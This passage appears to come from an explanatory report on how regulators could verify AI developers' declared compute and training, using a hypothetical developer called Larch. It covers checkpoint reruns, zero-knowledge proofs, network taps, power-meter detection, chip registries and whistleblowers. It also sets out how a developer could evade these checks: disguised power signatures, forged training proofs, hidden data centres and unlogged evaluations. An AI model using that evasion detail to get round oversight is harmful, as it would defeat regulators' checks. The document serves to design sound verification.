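The regulator could also buy and run its own small cluster. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the regulator supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The developer controls everything that leaves the room, including data connections and storage devices, so it can be confident that nobody takes the model.

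This works well for evaluations, because the regulator would not have to rely on Larch's chips for a record of what they ran. For training, the cluster could repeat selected parts of a run but could not observe the original run.

The regulator would still rely on the maker of its chips. If it buys the same type that Larch uses, a hidden flaw could affect both. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the developer to convert its code for a different type of chip and comparing the results. Simulating the original chip in software would avoid the conversion, but one expert they interviewed estimated the computational overhead at around 10,000 times, so it is practical only for tiny checks.

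### What a regulator could use in 2026

Ansari found no independent technical system in the EU, the UK or the United States for checking whether reported compute is accurate. Of the methods described here, Ansari rates cloud records and physical inspections as ready to use. Secure on-chip meters, attestation strong enough for regulators and FlexHEG all need research and development.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies had started in April 2026, the controls would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. In the meantime, Ansari suggests adapting existing counters for domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate, and saving guarantee processors for international agreements that need stronger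 evidence.

For now, each compute entry should state where its figure came from. Larch's entry might list a total from its own cluster software, a monthly record from the cloud provider, and signed counts from 18,000 of its 20,000 chips, with the chip model and firmware version. If that firmware later proves faulty, the regulator can search the log for every entry that relied on it and check which ones have other supporting evidence.

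## How a declared training run can be checked

A regulator can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings for each interval. The regulator reruns a random selection of intervals and checks whether it gets the same weights. A few hundred reruns can expose a developer that falsified even 1% of a run. However, researchers have tried such methods only on models far smaller than today's largest.

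### The training transcript

Shavit calls the full record of a run its training transcript. It contains the code and settings, the training data in the order they were used, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The settings include the random seed, a number from which the software generates all the run's random choices. Each checkpoint should also contain the optimiser's state, the running averages that help determine how much each weight changes. Nobody could resume training accurately from a checkpoint without them.

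Larch would commit to its transcript in stages:

1. Before training, it files hashes of the code, settings, dataset and starting weights.
2. During training, it files a hash of each checkpoint as it saves it.
3. After training, witnesses countersign a root that covers all these hashes. Only then does the regulator choose which parts to rerun.

The first filing has to come early, while Larch does not yet know what weights the run will produce and so cannot design a false plan to fit them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) also proposes that developers calculate the random seed from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character of the data would then change both the starting weights and the data order, which makes it very hard to pass off a different dataset as the source of the finished model.

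Suppose Larch saves 10,000 evenly spaced checkpoints while it trains its second model. Each segment, meaning the training between two checkpoints, covers 2 billion tokens and takes the 20,000 chips about 13 minutes. The hashes would take up only 320 kilobytes in the log. A burst of checkpoints arriving two minutes apart would suggest that Larch was using more chips than it declared, or was making the checkpoints up.

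Each checkpoint holds a terabyte of weights, and the optimiser's state could add another four terabytes. Larch would need about 50 petabytes to keep all 10,000 checkpoints.

### Rerunning a segment

If the regulator picks segment 4,217, the check works like this:

1. Larch supplies the checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and the code, settings and data for the training between them.
2. The checker hashes everything and compares the hashes with the log.
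3. The checker loads the starting checkpoint and trains on the data in the declared order.
4. The checker compares the resulting weights with the checkpoint that Larch saved at the end.

Choi and colleagues measure the difference as:

error = ‖R − E‖ ÷ ½(‖R − S‖ + ‖E − S‖)

S is the starting checkpoint, E is the saved end checkpoint and R is the result of the rerun. The double bars mean the straight-line distance between two sets of weights, treating each weight as a coordinate. If the weights moved about 10 units during the segment and the rerun finished 0.1 units from Larch's end checkpoint, the error is 1%. The segment passes if the error is below a set tolerance.

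This test would have made it much harder for Larch to lie about its first model. Larch would have needed a transcript that showed about a quarter of the true training but still ended at the real weights. If Larch had spread the missing training evenly, each segment would have contained about four times as much training as its declared data could explain. Rerunning a single segment would probably have exposed the lie.

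### How many segments to rerun

If a fraction f of the segments are false and the regulator reruns k of them at random, its chance of picking at least one false segment is approximately:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of Larch's 10,000 segments are false, rerunning 300 segments chosen at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one false segment. Those reruns take 3% of the original computation, or about $3 million for a run that cost $100 million.

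| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 reruns include one | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | About 60 |

The first row matters more for a rule about training data than for one about compute. One false segment changes the compute figure by only about 0.01%, which is too little for a regulator to care about. But that segment holds 2 billion tokens, which could include a great deal of material on dangerous pathogens.

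Larch could save storage by keeping only 1,000 checkpoints, but each segment would then be ten times longer. If 1% of the segments were false, the regulator would have to rerun about 260 of them, or 26% of the whole run, for the same 95% chance of catching at least one.

The calculation holds only if the regulator recognises every false segment it reruns. If it recognises only half of them, 300 reruns give a 78% chance of catching Larch, and the regulator needs about 600 to get back to 95%.

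### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

AI chips keep more digits, but they add huge numbers of values in parallel, in an order that can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. A different chip model, software version or number of chips can also change the order. Each update builds on the last, so two honest runs gradually drift apart, though short segments limit this drift.

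To set the tolerance, the regulator can run the same honest segment several times and measure how much the results differ. A loose tolerance could let through a segment with some undeclared data, while a tight one would lead to accusations against honest developers. False accusations are a serious problem because the regulator reruns many segments. If an honest segment fails one time in 100, then 300 reruns of an honest transcript have a 95% chance of at least one failure. For that chance to fall to 5%, an honest segment must fail no more than about once in 6,000 reruns. The regulator should rerun any failed segment before it accuses anyone.

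Developers can remove this variation by forcing the chips to do every calculation in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that this added an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% when training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips. Rerunning a truthfully declared segment on matching hardware and software then gives exactly the same weights, so the checker can compare hashes without allowing for small differences. This also makes it much safer to assume that the regulator will recognise a false segment.

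Fixing the order of calculations may slow training more for the largest models. Developers often split single layers of these models across several chips, and existing methods then cut the bandwidth between those chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this, but developers would have to build it first.

Variation also affects inference, the use of a model to produce answers. If one word changes, everything the model writes after it may change too. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation, which would help a regulator check synthetic data or the practice attempts a model makes in reinforcement learning.

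### From proof-of-learning to training witnesses

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, the first of these methods, to settle disputes over who had trained a model. As Shavit describes it, the checker confirms that the starting weights look random, then picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and reruns the training between them. Researchers later showed that proofs in early schemes of this kind could be forged.

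A regulator has a harder task than a judge deciding who owns a model. Someone who steals a model has only the finished weights, whereas Larch has the true transcript and can adapt it. Larch might also spend more on a forgery than it did on the original run.

Choi and colleagues designed their 2023 method, proof-of-training-data, for this kind of opponent. Besides reruns, it uses a test of the model's memory, which takes less compute. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The checker therefore tests each checkpoint on a sample of the data that Larch says came just before it. If the checkpoint shows no advantage, the model probably did not train on those data at that point.

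The experiments covered GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that was trained for the study, and published checkpoints of other models with up to 1 billion parameters. With 1% of the data from each segment, the new tests took 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting reruns.

The memory test can show that a developer left out data it claimed to use, but it can't find undeclared data, because the checker doesn't know which text to try. The regulator therefore still needs reruns. In the GPT-2 experiments, a rerun revealed the difference when a segment contained 5% extra data from GitHub, a site for sharing code. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss smaller additions and that they have no proof it would withstand new attacks.

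It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot commit in advance to data that the model produces as it goes.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every update to the weights instead of only occasional checkpoints. For each update, the software adds compact fingerprints of the weights before and after, along with hashes of the data, to a signed, append-only chain. During training, it also replays about 1% of the updates to check that they followed the declared procedure.

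They tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the tests that spread training over two H100 chips, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It detected nearly all data changes of the size that researchers have found can corrupt a model. But a 19% increase would add 17 days to Larch's 90-day run, and Larch's model is about 250 times larger than the largest one they tested.

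The system relies on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy the program's code, imitate it or alter it without breaking the record. That seems reasonable for the system's main purpose, which is to let researchers trust one another's published results. But a regulator that suspects a large developer would want the replays run on a machine the developer doesn't control.

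### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All these methods require someone to rerun the training with the real weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof would let Larch show that it had trained a committed model correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing either. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes what such a proof should rule out, including skipped or reordered updates, changed settings and data the rules don't allow.

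*zkDL* (2023) describes itself as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called Kaizen, which takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network.

The largest training computation listed in the review *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) is a single step of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion parameters. The system, VeriLoRA, takes two to four minutes to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. It proves only a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A proof of full training would have to cover changes to every weight over many thousands of steps.

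These proofs are slow because they must account for every intermediate value in the calculation. They also replace the fast, low-precision arithmetic of AI chips with exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, Larch's cluster would need more than 120,000 years to prove its 90-day run.

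Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design could avoid most of this cost. During training, the developer would commit to intermediate results, and network devices would record traffic between servers. The developer would later prove only a random sample of the calculations. They estimate this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that a working proof of concept is about three years away.

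Nobody has built the full system yet, and the paper lists 13 open problems. The first version would leave out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres, so it would not cover many of the runs regulators care about most.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests the finished model instead of verifying the training process. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model does on it. The work required doesn't depend on how long training took. The proof could support an evaluation entry in the log, but it gives no information about training compute.

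| Method | Largest model tested | What it checked | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters for the memory test, 124 million for reruns | Whether the declared data match the checkpoints | 1.3% of training compute, plus reruns |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Recorded updates, with about 1% replayed | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | One step of limited fine-tuning | About 1,000 times the step itself |
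| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | The main operations in one test of a finished model | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | No full test | Samples from a whole training run | An estimated 2% to 10% of training cost |

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs usually reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the procedure private. For the next few years, though, reruns are more realistic than zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly makes checks on isolated machines its tentative first choice and zero-knowledge proofs its fallback.

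### Where the reruns could take place

Larch will not want to send its weights and training data to a regulator. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Larch would bring in the parts of the transcript the regulator chose, the cluster would check them against the hashes in the log and rerun them, and only the result would leave the cluster.

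A national regulator should probably run the cluster itself and let the developer control what information leaves it, an arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe for model tests. Rival governments would probably need a neutral site that both could guard.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would also separate the machines that do the reruns from small, simple devices that hash the data, compare results and control what information gets out. Both sides could inspect these devices much more thoroughly than a whole cluster.

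With 1,000 chips of the same type as Larch's, at the same utilisation, the regulator would need about four hours for each segment and 54 days for all 300. That cluster could check about six such runs a year. Larch would have to bring in up to 3 petabytes of checkpoints, and the regulator should erase or destroy the drives afterwards.

Matching the hardware could be difficult if a developer trains on chips of its own design, because the regulator could buy them only from the company it was checking. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could rerun the chosen segment itself and save checkpoints much more often. If Larch divided its 13-minute segment into 100 pieces, each would cover about eight seconds of the original training, and the regulator could rerun one in under three minutes on its 1,000 chips. But checking one random piece would usually miss a fault confined to a single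 piece, so the regulator would still need to check several.

### What a successful check proves

If all 300 reruns match, the regulator has strong evidence that the declared run could have produced these weights. It should also compare the hash of the final checkpoint with the hash in Larch's evaluation entry, to confirm that Larch tested the same model. If the chips' firmware recorded pieces of the weights during training, those pieces should match the transcript too.

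The transcript covers only part of Larch's declared compute. It contains the synthetic data but doesn't show how much compute went into generating it, so Larch would need separate records of that work.

A successful check also doesn't rule out undeclared runs. Shavit notes that companies that voluntarily publish hashes of their transcripts could still have trained models they never disclosed. Larch could pass every test on its second model while training an undeclared third model in another building.

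## How undeclared training runs can be detected

A regulator needs evidence from outside the log to find a training run that a developer never declared. It can work out how much computing the developer's known chips could have done and subtract what the developer declared. Inspections, network taps and power meters can then help explain the remainder. If the regulator doesn't know a data centre exists, it has to rely on chip sales records, informants and intelligence.

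Suppose Larch trains a third model and files nothing. The log would show no gap, because it records only what developers file. But training the model would use chips, electricity and engineers' time, and any of these may leave evidence elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues separate checking that declared work matches its description from checking that there was no undeclared work. Undeclared work can take place in a known data centre, in a hidden one, or on a large, scattered collection of chips. A regulator can meter only the data centres it knows about, so detecting undeclared work elsewhere requires different evidence.

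### Compute accounting in known data centres

For a known data centre, the basic calculation resembles the one that nuclear inspectors use:

unexplained chip time = available chip time − declared use − confirmed idle time

A chip-day is one chip for one day. Suppose Larch has 30,000 chips in its known data centres, and the regulator examines a 180-day period. The figures for synthetic data and discarded branches are based on the same 40% utilisation as the final training run.

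| Item | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Available: 30,000 chips for 180 days | 5,400,000 |
| Final training run of the second model | −1,800,000 |
| Synthetic data | −720,000 |
| Discarded branches | −580,000 |
| Serving customers | −1,300,000 |
| Repairs and confirmed idle time | −350,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **650,000** |

The remaining 650,000 chip-days limit how large a third model Larch could have trained. They amount to about 2.2 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, and only 5.6 × 10^25 even at the chips' full speed. The regulator can therefore rule out an undeclared run above 10^26 on these chips, but not one above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The remainder doesn't prove that Larch trained a third model, because its staff may have run hundreds of small experiments without recording them properly.

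Some of the entries are uncertain too. If the second model's training had achieved 50% utilisation instead of 40%, it would have needed only 1.44 million chip-days, leaving another 360,000 unexplained. Baker and colleagues describe estimating the best achievable utilisation as an unsolved research problem. Idle time also needs evidence, such as low power readings, because the developer could otherwise record any chip-days as idle.

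### How many chips to inspect

Shavit proposes that inspectors check a random sample of a developer's chips. The chips' firmware would have to occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in memory, a feature no chip company is known to offer yet. A chip used in an undeclared run would probably hold a fingerprint that matched none of the declared runs.

An inspector first checks the serial number, which confirms that this is the right chip and that Larch still owns it. The inspector then reads the fingerprints and checks the recording mechanism for signs of tampering. If Larch doesn't want inspectors in its data centre, it can remove the server's storage devices and send the server to a neutral site.

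The number of chips to inspect in each period is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × Tm ÷ T

The symbols mean:

- **s**: the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- **p**: the chance of catching the run that the regulator wants
- **H**: the size, in FLOP, above which a training run counts as large
- **a**: the operations one chip can perform in a day
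- **T**: the length of the training run in days
- **C**: the number of chips the developer owns
- **f**: the average number of fingerprints each chip records in a day
- **Tm**: the length of a monitoring period in days
- **e**: the mathematical constant, about 2.718

The smallest number of chips that could do H operations in T days is H ÷ (a × T). Dividing that number by C gives the share of the developer's chips it represents. The chance that a chip records at least one fingerprint during a monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f × Tm). Multiplying this chance by the share gives the chance that one randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence. The two logarithms convert that result into the number of inspections needed to reach p, and the last fraction spreads them over the run.

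In one of Shavit's examples, a developer owns 100,000 H100 chips and H is 9.9 × 10^24. Each chip can perform 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day and records a fingerprint every ten days on average, so f = 0.1. The run lasts a year (T = 365). The regulator inspects every 30 days (Tm = 30) and wants a 90% chance of catching the run (p = 0.9).

The run needs at least 314 chips, or 0.31% of the total. Each chip has a 95% chance of recording a fingerprint in 30 days, so inspecting a random chip has about a 0.30% chance of finding a fingerprint from the run. The formula gives s ≈ 63.4 inspections every 30 days, or 771 a year.

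With one million chips and H = 10^26, the answer is about 763 a year. The developer owns ten times as many chips, but the run also needs about ten times as many, so the proportion hardly changes. Smaller runs are much harder to catch:

| Chips owned | Size of run (H) | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.14 × 10^23, about the size of GPT-3 | 24,300 |
| 100,000 | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 |
| 100,000 | 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 |
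| 1,000,000 | 10^25 | 7,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^26 | 763 |

The guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H operations. Fingerprints from the first H operations cannot show that a run exceeded the threshold, because the developer could have stopped there. The inspector needs a fingerprint from after that point, and the formula assumes that the run continues for at least another H operations. To get the same guarantee for any run above 10^26 operations, the regulator would have to set H to 5 × 10^25, which doubles the inspections to about 1,530 a year.

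Shavit assumes that training uses each chip's full speed, which makes undeclared runs harder to detect. At 40% utilisation, a run would need two and a half times as many chips, so about 305 inspections a year would be enough for the million-chip example. Training for longer on fewer chips hardly helps a developer avoid detection, because inspectors have more opportunities to sample each chip.

Several companies could each contribute a small share of their chips to one secret run. To detect this, the regulator would have to treat all their chips as one pool, which would require many more inspections. Shavit estimates that a worldwide system to detect runs of about 10^25 operations would need some 232,000 inspections a year if there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the system would need 232 inspectors, compared with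 the roughly 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

### Recording everything that enters or leaves

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues suggest tapping the links between chips and comparing the traffic with the declared work. The regulator could add some versions of the tap to existing clusters, but the strongest would need new hardware around the chips.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put the taps at the edge of the data centre instead. A secret model is of little use to Larch if neither the model nor its answers can leave the building unnoticed. For traffic coming in, their design works like this:

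1. A gateway removes the encryption that protected the data on its way to the data centre.
2. A device on the cable replaces technical details, such as arbitrary identification numbers, that could carry hidden messages. It also changes the timing of the data for the same reason.
3. The device hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the regulator. Larch stores the contents.
4. The regulator later picks hashes at random, and Larch sends the matching contents to a secure facility.
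5. The facility reruns the declared work and checks that it matches the recorded traffic, without showing the contents to the regulator.

Outgoing traffic takes the same route in reverse. The hashes travel to the regulator by optical fibre, and a simple splitter gives Larch a copy of everything the regulator receives. Larch can therefore check that its secrets aren't leaking, and neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls.

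If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, regardless of total traffic. If only 0.001% were false, the chance would fall to about 3%. These figures are calculations rather than test results. Cankaya and colleagues present a design and a feasibility assessment. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts.

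The design also assumes that somebody watches the building for secret connections. It doesn't stop Larch from training a model inside. Customers' questions can contain hidden messages because people can type whatever they like. Checking the records depends on rerunning the work exactly, which rounding differences make difficult.

Storage could also be a burden. Services that send their answers one token at a time add roughly 200 bytes of packaging to each token. At a trillion tokens a month, that would be about 200 terabytes of packaging alone, which Larch would have to keep for as long as the rules required.

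### Recognising training from a chip's power supply

A regulator can measure electricity with its own equipment, without relying on the developer's chips or software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current.

Earlier systems learned from examples of training and other work. Kimpson notes that they were accurate on ordinary training, but that one system's detection rate fell to 43% against a disguise it had not learned to recognise. Kimpson's monitor instead uses a reference recording of declared work only: waiting for requests, reading prompts and generating answers. It compares five-second windows of electrical current with this reference and raises an alarm if three of five consecutive windows look different.

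The test day included 188 complete episodes of hidden training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but the rate it implies would be far too high for a large cluster. If each of the 20,000 chips that trained Larch's second model had its own monitor, inspectors would get about 2,300 false alarms an hour. An alarm also doesn't show that a chip was training a model, because the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI.

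The monitor depends on a reference recording of the declared tasks. If somebody forgets to include one, the monitor raises false alarms. When the recording covered only answer generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so a regulator would soon notice the mistake.

A corrupt reference recording is more dangerous because it can make the monitor fail without warning. If Larch trains a model while the regulator is making the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal. An honest mistake in setting the alarm threshold can have the same effect. In one test of this kind of failure, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

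A regulator can look for a corrupt reference recording by running some known training and checking that the monitor flags it. A working monitor flagged 100% of the known training, while a faulty one flagged 0.17%. This check doesn't catch every corrupt recording, so the regulator also has to supervise the recording. It should record on several days, because a monitor using references from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

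These results come from one chip running a model with 168 million parameters, about 3,000 times smaller than Larch's. The test day included less than half an hour of declared answer generation. Kimpson did not test the monitor against a developer that adapted its disguise to evade it.

### Recognising training from a building's power supply

A regulator is more likely to get permission for one power meter on a datacentre than for thousands of probes inside it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates what such a meter would record.

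Chips that train a large model together tend to work in step. They calculate, then exchange results while drawing less power, and repeat this about once a second. This rhythm drifts when a chip slows down or overheats, so Kimpson and colleagues use a detector that follows the rhythm as it changes.

When the simulated developer did not try to hide its training runs, the detector caught at least 96% of them from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%.

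A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per period would produce about three false alarms a day. Combining the evidence from the whole day works better. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise, and in the hardest case the detector missed 73% of the five-minute periods. With a full day's evidence combined, it still caught at least 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

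In a small training experiment, that disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%. A developer that nearly doubles the compute used in its secret run has nearly twice as much chip time to account for.

Nobody has tested the method on a real data centre. The simulated training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to design the simulated inference themselves and have not checked it against real traces. Other work with a regular rhythm, including some large batches of questions, can also set off the detector. Batteries that smooth a data centre's electricity demand could weaken the signal, so the regulator might need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

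The method works best where the developer says it only serves customers. If Larch has declared a training run in the building, the meter will show a training rhythm anyway, and the regulator would struggle to tell whether an undeclared second run was also under way.

### Why power says less about quantity

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask how much hidden computation a power meter could miss. The answer depends on the energy used per operation, which varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings. On an Nvidia A100, they measured from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Even with 16-bit numbers alone, the figure ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

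If Larch declares a certain amount of 16-bit work, the regulator has to accept any energy reading that this work could plausibly produce. But the work may have used less energy than the maximum, and hidden computation could account for the difference. The largest amount that the energy reading can hide is:

B = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b

B is the hidden computation as a fraction of what the machine could do in the declared number format, and h is the fraction of that capacity that the declared work uses. r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation might take, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden operation might take. The last term, b, allows for uncertainty about the energy the chip uses when it isn't calculating.

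The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. An A100 can work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so this second limit is 2 × (1 − h). More declared work provides more cover but leaves less time, and the worst case comes at h = 0.42, where the two limits meet:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

2 × (1 − 0.42) = 1.16

The meter may fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity if every uncertainty favours the developer at once, which may be impossible in practice. In a test, the researchers hid 41%.

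The regulator can lower the bound if it has more information. The last column of the table applies each fraction to the 20,000 chips that trained Larch's second model. At full speed, those chips could have performed 1.56 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The column is only an illustration, because the fractions come from individual A100s and nobody has worked out the bound for a whole data centre.

| What the regulator knows or assumes | Hidden work as a share of declared capacity | Equivalent for Larch |
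|---|---|---|
| The power reading and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Also the energy that the declared work takes, from rerunning it | 0.34 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| Also that the hidden work resembles one of two tested AI calculations | 0.071 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Also that the chip was active throughout | 0.059 | 9.2 × 10^24 |

Larch's figure falls below 10^25 only under the strictest conditions. From the second row down, the regulator also has to know the chip's clock speed and how the work used the chip's memory. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of confirming the clock speed is ready for use. They also assume that rerunning the work on the regulator's chips would use nearly the same energy per operation, an assumption they tested only on chips of the same model.

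A regulator can recognise training more easily than it can put an upper limit on how much took place. Training has a distinctive pattern, and a longer recording provides more evidence of it. A longer recording also averages out the meter's errors, but the regulator still doesn't know how much energy each operation took, so the estimate of quantity remains uncertain.

### Chip registries and hidden data centres

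All of these methods depend on the regulator being able to find the chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau run a central registry of AI chips' serial numbers and owners to catch smugglers. A regulator could use the same registry to find out how many chips Larch should have.

The US government's existing export filings are a poor substitute for a chip registry, because they record shipments, not which chips a building contains today. Buyers get their chips from Nvidia, server builders or many small resellers, and a registry would need an update at every sale. Shavit argues that tracking is feasible because few companies make advanced chips, so the record can begin at the factory. It would still miss many older chips, which could together support a fairly large undeclared run.

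The regulator could test the registry by asking for particular chips at short notice. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send the chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If a tenth of Larch's registered chips had gone to a secret site, 29 random requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips. The requests should cause little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. About 0.45% of a group of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre needed replacing each year.

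A chip can also help confirm where it is by sending a signed reply to a server at a known location. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The check works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, and a determined adversary can distort the measured delays. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

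If chips were never entered in the registry, the regulator has to look for signs of the building that houses them. At 700 watts each, 20,000 chips draw 14 megawatts before cooling, so the electricity supplier should have a record of a large customer, though that customer could equally be an ordinary data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest satellite images and public information as further clues, but regard them as less reliable than their main methods.

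### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A secret training run requires people to install the chips, write the training code and pay for the electricity. Those people may know about the run even if Larch has hidden the data centre or bought its chips through another company.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. They favour narrow, confidential channels that let an employee report an undeclared run to the authorities without publishing trade secrets. A programme's success depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are. If 50 people know about Larch's third model, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 64%. If only five people know, it is under 10%. Their decisions are unlikely to be independent, though, since colleagues may share loyalties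 or fears.

A tamper-evident log makes a tip about an undeclared training run much easier to check. Suppose an engineer reports that a developer trained a model from March to May. The regulator can search the log for an entry from those months, and the developer cannot insert a backdated entry after learning of the complaint. The engineer may also know which chips were used, which would tell inspectors where to look.

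Interviews can help explain the 650,000 missing chip-days. An inspector could ask several engineers separately what a group of chips was doing in a particular week, then compare their answers with the job records. Inconsistent answers are a reason to investigate further, since they may be honest mistakes. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie-detection technology might help, but warn that authorities could abuse it.

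Intelligence agencies can look for hidden data centres without the developer's cooperation, by using informants, intercepting communications or hacking. These methods are most relevant between rival countries. They might also give a domestic regulator a useful warning, but outsiders would find it hard to check the evidence.

### Why undeclared evaluation runs are harder to find

Evaluations use too little compute for most of these methods to notice. Larch's hacking test had 200 attempts. If each used a million tokens, the model processed 200 million tokens in total. For Larch's model of 5 × 10^11 parameters, at two operations per parameter and token, that takes:

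2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^8) = 2 × 10^20 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, that is about six chip-days. Text generation often uses chips less efficiently, but even 60 chip-days would be less than 0.01% of Larch's unexplained remainder. Baker and colleagues designed their framework for work that uses thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller projects.

An evaluation also looks like ordinary use of a model. The chips generate answers, as they do for customers, so their power use doesn't follow the rhythm of training. Any fingerprints of the weights would match a model that Larch had already declared. If the test ran entirely inside the data centre, its transcripts might never cross the tapped cables.

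Filing plans in advance doesn't stop Larch from running a private test first. The people who ran that test are probably the best source of evidence. A regulator could ask the evaluation team, including those who leave, to list the tests they worked on, and then compare their lists with the log.
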